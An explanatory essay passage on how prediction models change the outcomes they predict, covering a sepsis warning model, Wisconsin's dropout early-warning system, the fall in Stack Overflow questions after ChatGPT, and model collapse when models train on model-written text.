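These results cover a simple case where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. The study used no patient data, and its links to hospital practice are only suggestive. Doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook, for whom they consider it futile. If the treatment would have helped some of these patients, their early deaths without it would still make the score look correct.

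Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with a 2021 test by Wong and colleagues of a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Low accuracy in such a test may mean that the model works badly in new hospitals, or that doctors heeded its warnings and prevented some of the cases. A hospital can't tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

Researchers usually estimate a model's effect by comparing a hospital's outcomes before and after it adopts the model. But staff, patients and other treatments change too, and an improvement in any of them would look like a benefit of the model. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. Such a trial needs enough separate groups to average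 out their differences, and conversations between doctors with and without the model can obscure its effect. They note that guidance from American and European medical regulators still concentrates on monitoring how well models predict.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

When a pupil is predicted to drop out, the school wants that prediction to turn out wrong. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran an early-warning system that used more than 40 features, such as test scores, family income and school size, to predict whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. It labelled about 11 per cent of them high risk and recommended that schools attend to these pupils first.

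Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions for about 215,000 pupils with their outcomes. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80, below the 0.86 the department had expected from earlier work.

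The scores also understated pupils' chances of graduating. Among White pupils with a predicted chance of about 35 per cent, about 80 per cent graduated. As with the sepsis model, the warnings may have caused some of this error, in this case by leading schools to help pupils graduate. But that help would have had to raise the graduation rate by about 45 percentage points to explain all of the error, far more than any effect the researchers found.

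To estimate the effect, they compared pupils whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff between two labels. Manipulation spoiled this kind of comparison in Colombia, but Wisconsin's department calculated the scores itself, so schools had no obvious way to move a particular pupil across the cutoff.

Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff in districts that used the system, being labelled high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate-risk rather than low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

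The study did not reliably detect a benefit, but it did not rule out a large one either. With this much uncertainty, an estimate for the high-risk label would have had to reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. Five points is roughly the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation.

The comparison used pupils with a milder warning in place of pupils with no warning. If counsellors helped both groups equally, it would show no effect even if the system had helped both. If counsellors with little time helped high-risk pupils instead of moderate-risk ones, the difference would exaggerate the system's total benefit. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far below the cutoff, who may need a different kind of help.

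Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier trial that avoids this problem. In 2014, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to use an early-warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence but no measurable change in suspensions or low grades. A year was too short to see whether more pupils graduated.

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin never prescribed what schools should do when a pupil's score showed a high risk of dropping out, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. It is therefore unclear whether the help failed or pupils never received any.

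Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that individual scores were needed. They trained a second model that used only facts about schools and districts. The 11 per cent of pupils it rated most at risk had a graduation rate of 68 per cent, against 61 per cent for the group chosen using individual data as well. If help raised every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group, but this assumes that both groups would benefit equally. The simpler model also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. It works in Wisconsin because dropout is concentrated there, with five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounting for a tenth of dropouts.

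### Fewer questions for the next model

Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and AI developers used the answers to train language models. Now many programmers ask a chatbot instead, and the exchange stays private. The next model will have fewer human answers to learn from, even though nobody is trying to influence it.

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts of new questions.

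| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The count leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

Questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT's release, and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that many users blame hostile moderators. Comparing activity before and after the release therefore attributes too much of the decline to chatbots. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024), for example, found 22 per cent fewer answers after the release, but the earlier decline would have caused some of that drop anyway. The earlier decline averaged only about 7 per cent a year, however, so it can't account for the 96 per cent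 fall over the next three years.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, used similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less as stand-ins for a Stack Overflow without chatbots. The preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), names them as the site's Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and forums for mathematics, at which it was worse. Activity on Stack Overflow fell significantly relative to these sites.

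None of these comparison sites is a perfect match. Some Russian and Chinese programmers probably found ways to use ChatGPT, which would make the estimated effect too small, and the war in Ukraine may have changed activity on the Russian site for other reasons. Mathematics forums stop being a useful comparison once chatbots become good at mathematics. Burtch and colleagues (2024), whose results *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises, found a decline on Stack Overflow but none on Reddit. This makes a general loss of interest in online forums a less likely explanation, although people also visit Reddit for company, which programming sites offer little of.

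The studies differ on what kind of question disappeared. The preprint found that posts got similar votes before and after ChatGPT, which suggests that the site lost more than duplicates and poor questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 per cent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. Basic questions declined most clearly on topics that Stack Overflow already covered well, where a model trained on the site should be most helpful.

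Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge persists is true only of its share of questions. If the shares for Python questions held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 three years later.

In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a vice-president of the company replies that people have changed how they find knowledge, but the knowledge has not disappeared. This is reasonable for old questions, whose answers remain online, but less reassuring for software released after most people had stopped posting.

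### Training on model-written text

Developers could fill the gap with model-generated text, and some of this text also enters their training data unnoticed. Stack Overflow banned such text soon after ChatGPT appeared, but Han and colleagues note that it enforced the ban imperfectly. When each model trains on the previous model's output, errors can accumulate. Researchers call the result model collapse, which *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes as a gradual loss of information about the real data.

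Rare cases are especially likely to disappear when models learn from their predecessors' answers. Suppose one answer in 100 describes an unusual fault, and each model learns from 100 answers sampled from its predecessor. The chance that a sample omits the fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it does, the fault never appears in the next model's answers or in those of its successors.

Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2024. The later dispute is largely about whether the old data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares two ways of training a series of linear models. If each model's output replaces the earlier data, the squared error on new cases grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the output is added to the earlier data, including the original human data, the error stays below a fairly small limit.

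The 100 thermometer readings show why. Their mean is off by about 0.03 °C. Suppose a model learns this mean and generates 100 new readings around it, with the same scatter, for the next model. If each model learns only from the latest readings, every round adds a fresh error of the same size, and after ten rounds the typical error is 0.095 °C. If each model learns from all the readings so far, the new ones count for half of the data in the second round, a third in the third and so on. The squared error is then the original one multiplied by

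1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds 1.65, so the typical error stays below 0.04 °C.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* argues that adding data is closer to what happens in practice than replacing it, since old web pages don't vanish when new ones appear. This is a strong reply to the most alarming predictions, but the paper's theory counts error as collapse only if it grows without limit, so a model can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained on human data alone. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, other work finds that training remains stable when developers add only a small proportion of model-written data to the real data.

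All these studies use a model trained on the original data to represent a world without model-written text. This assumes that the original data still describe the world correctly. In the thermometer example, the true temperature never changes, so the first 100 readings keep pulling the estimate towards it. If the temperature later rises by 2 °C and nobody takes new readings, the old ones hold the estimate near the old temperature. Similarly, human answers from before 2022 don't cover a programming library released in 2026, even if a developer keeps all of them.
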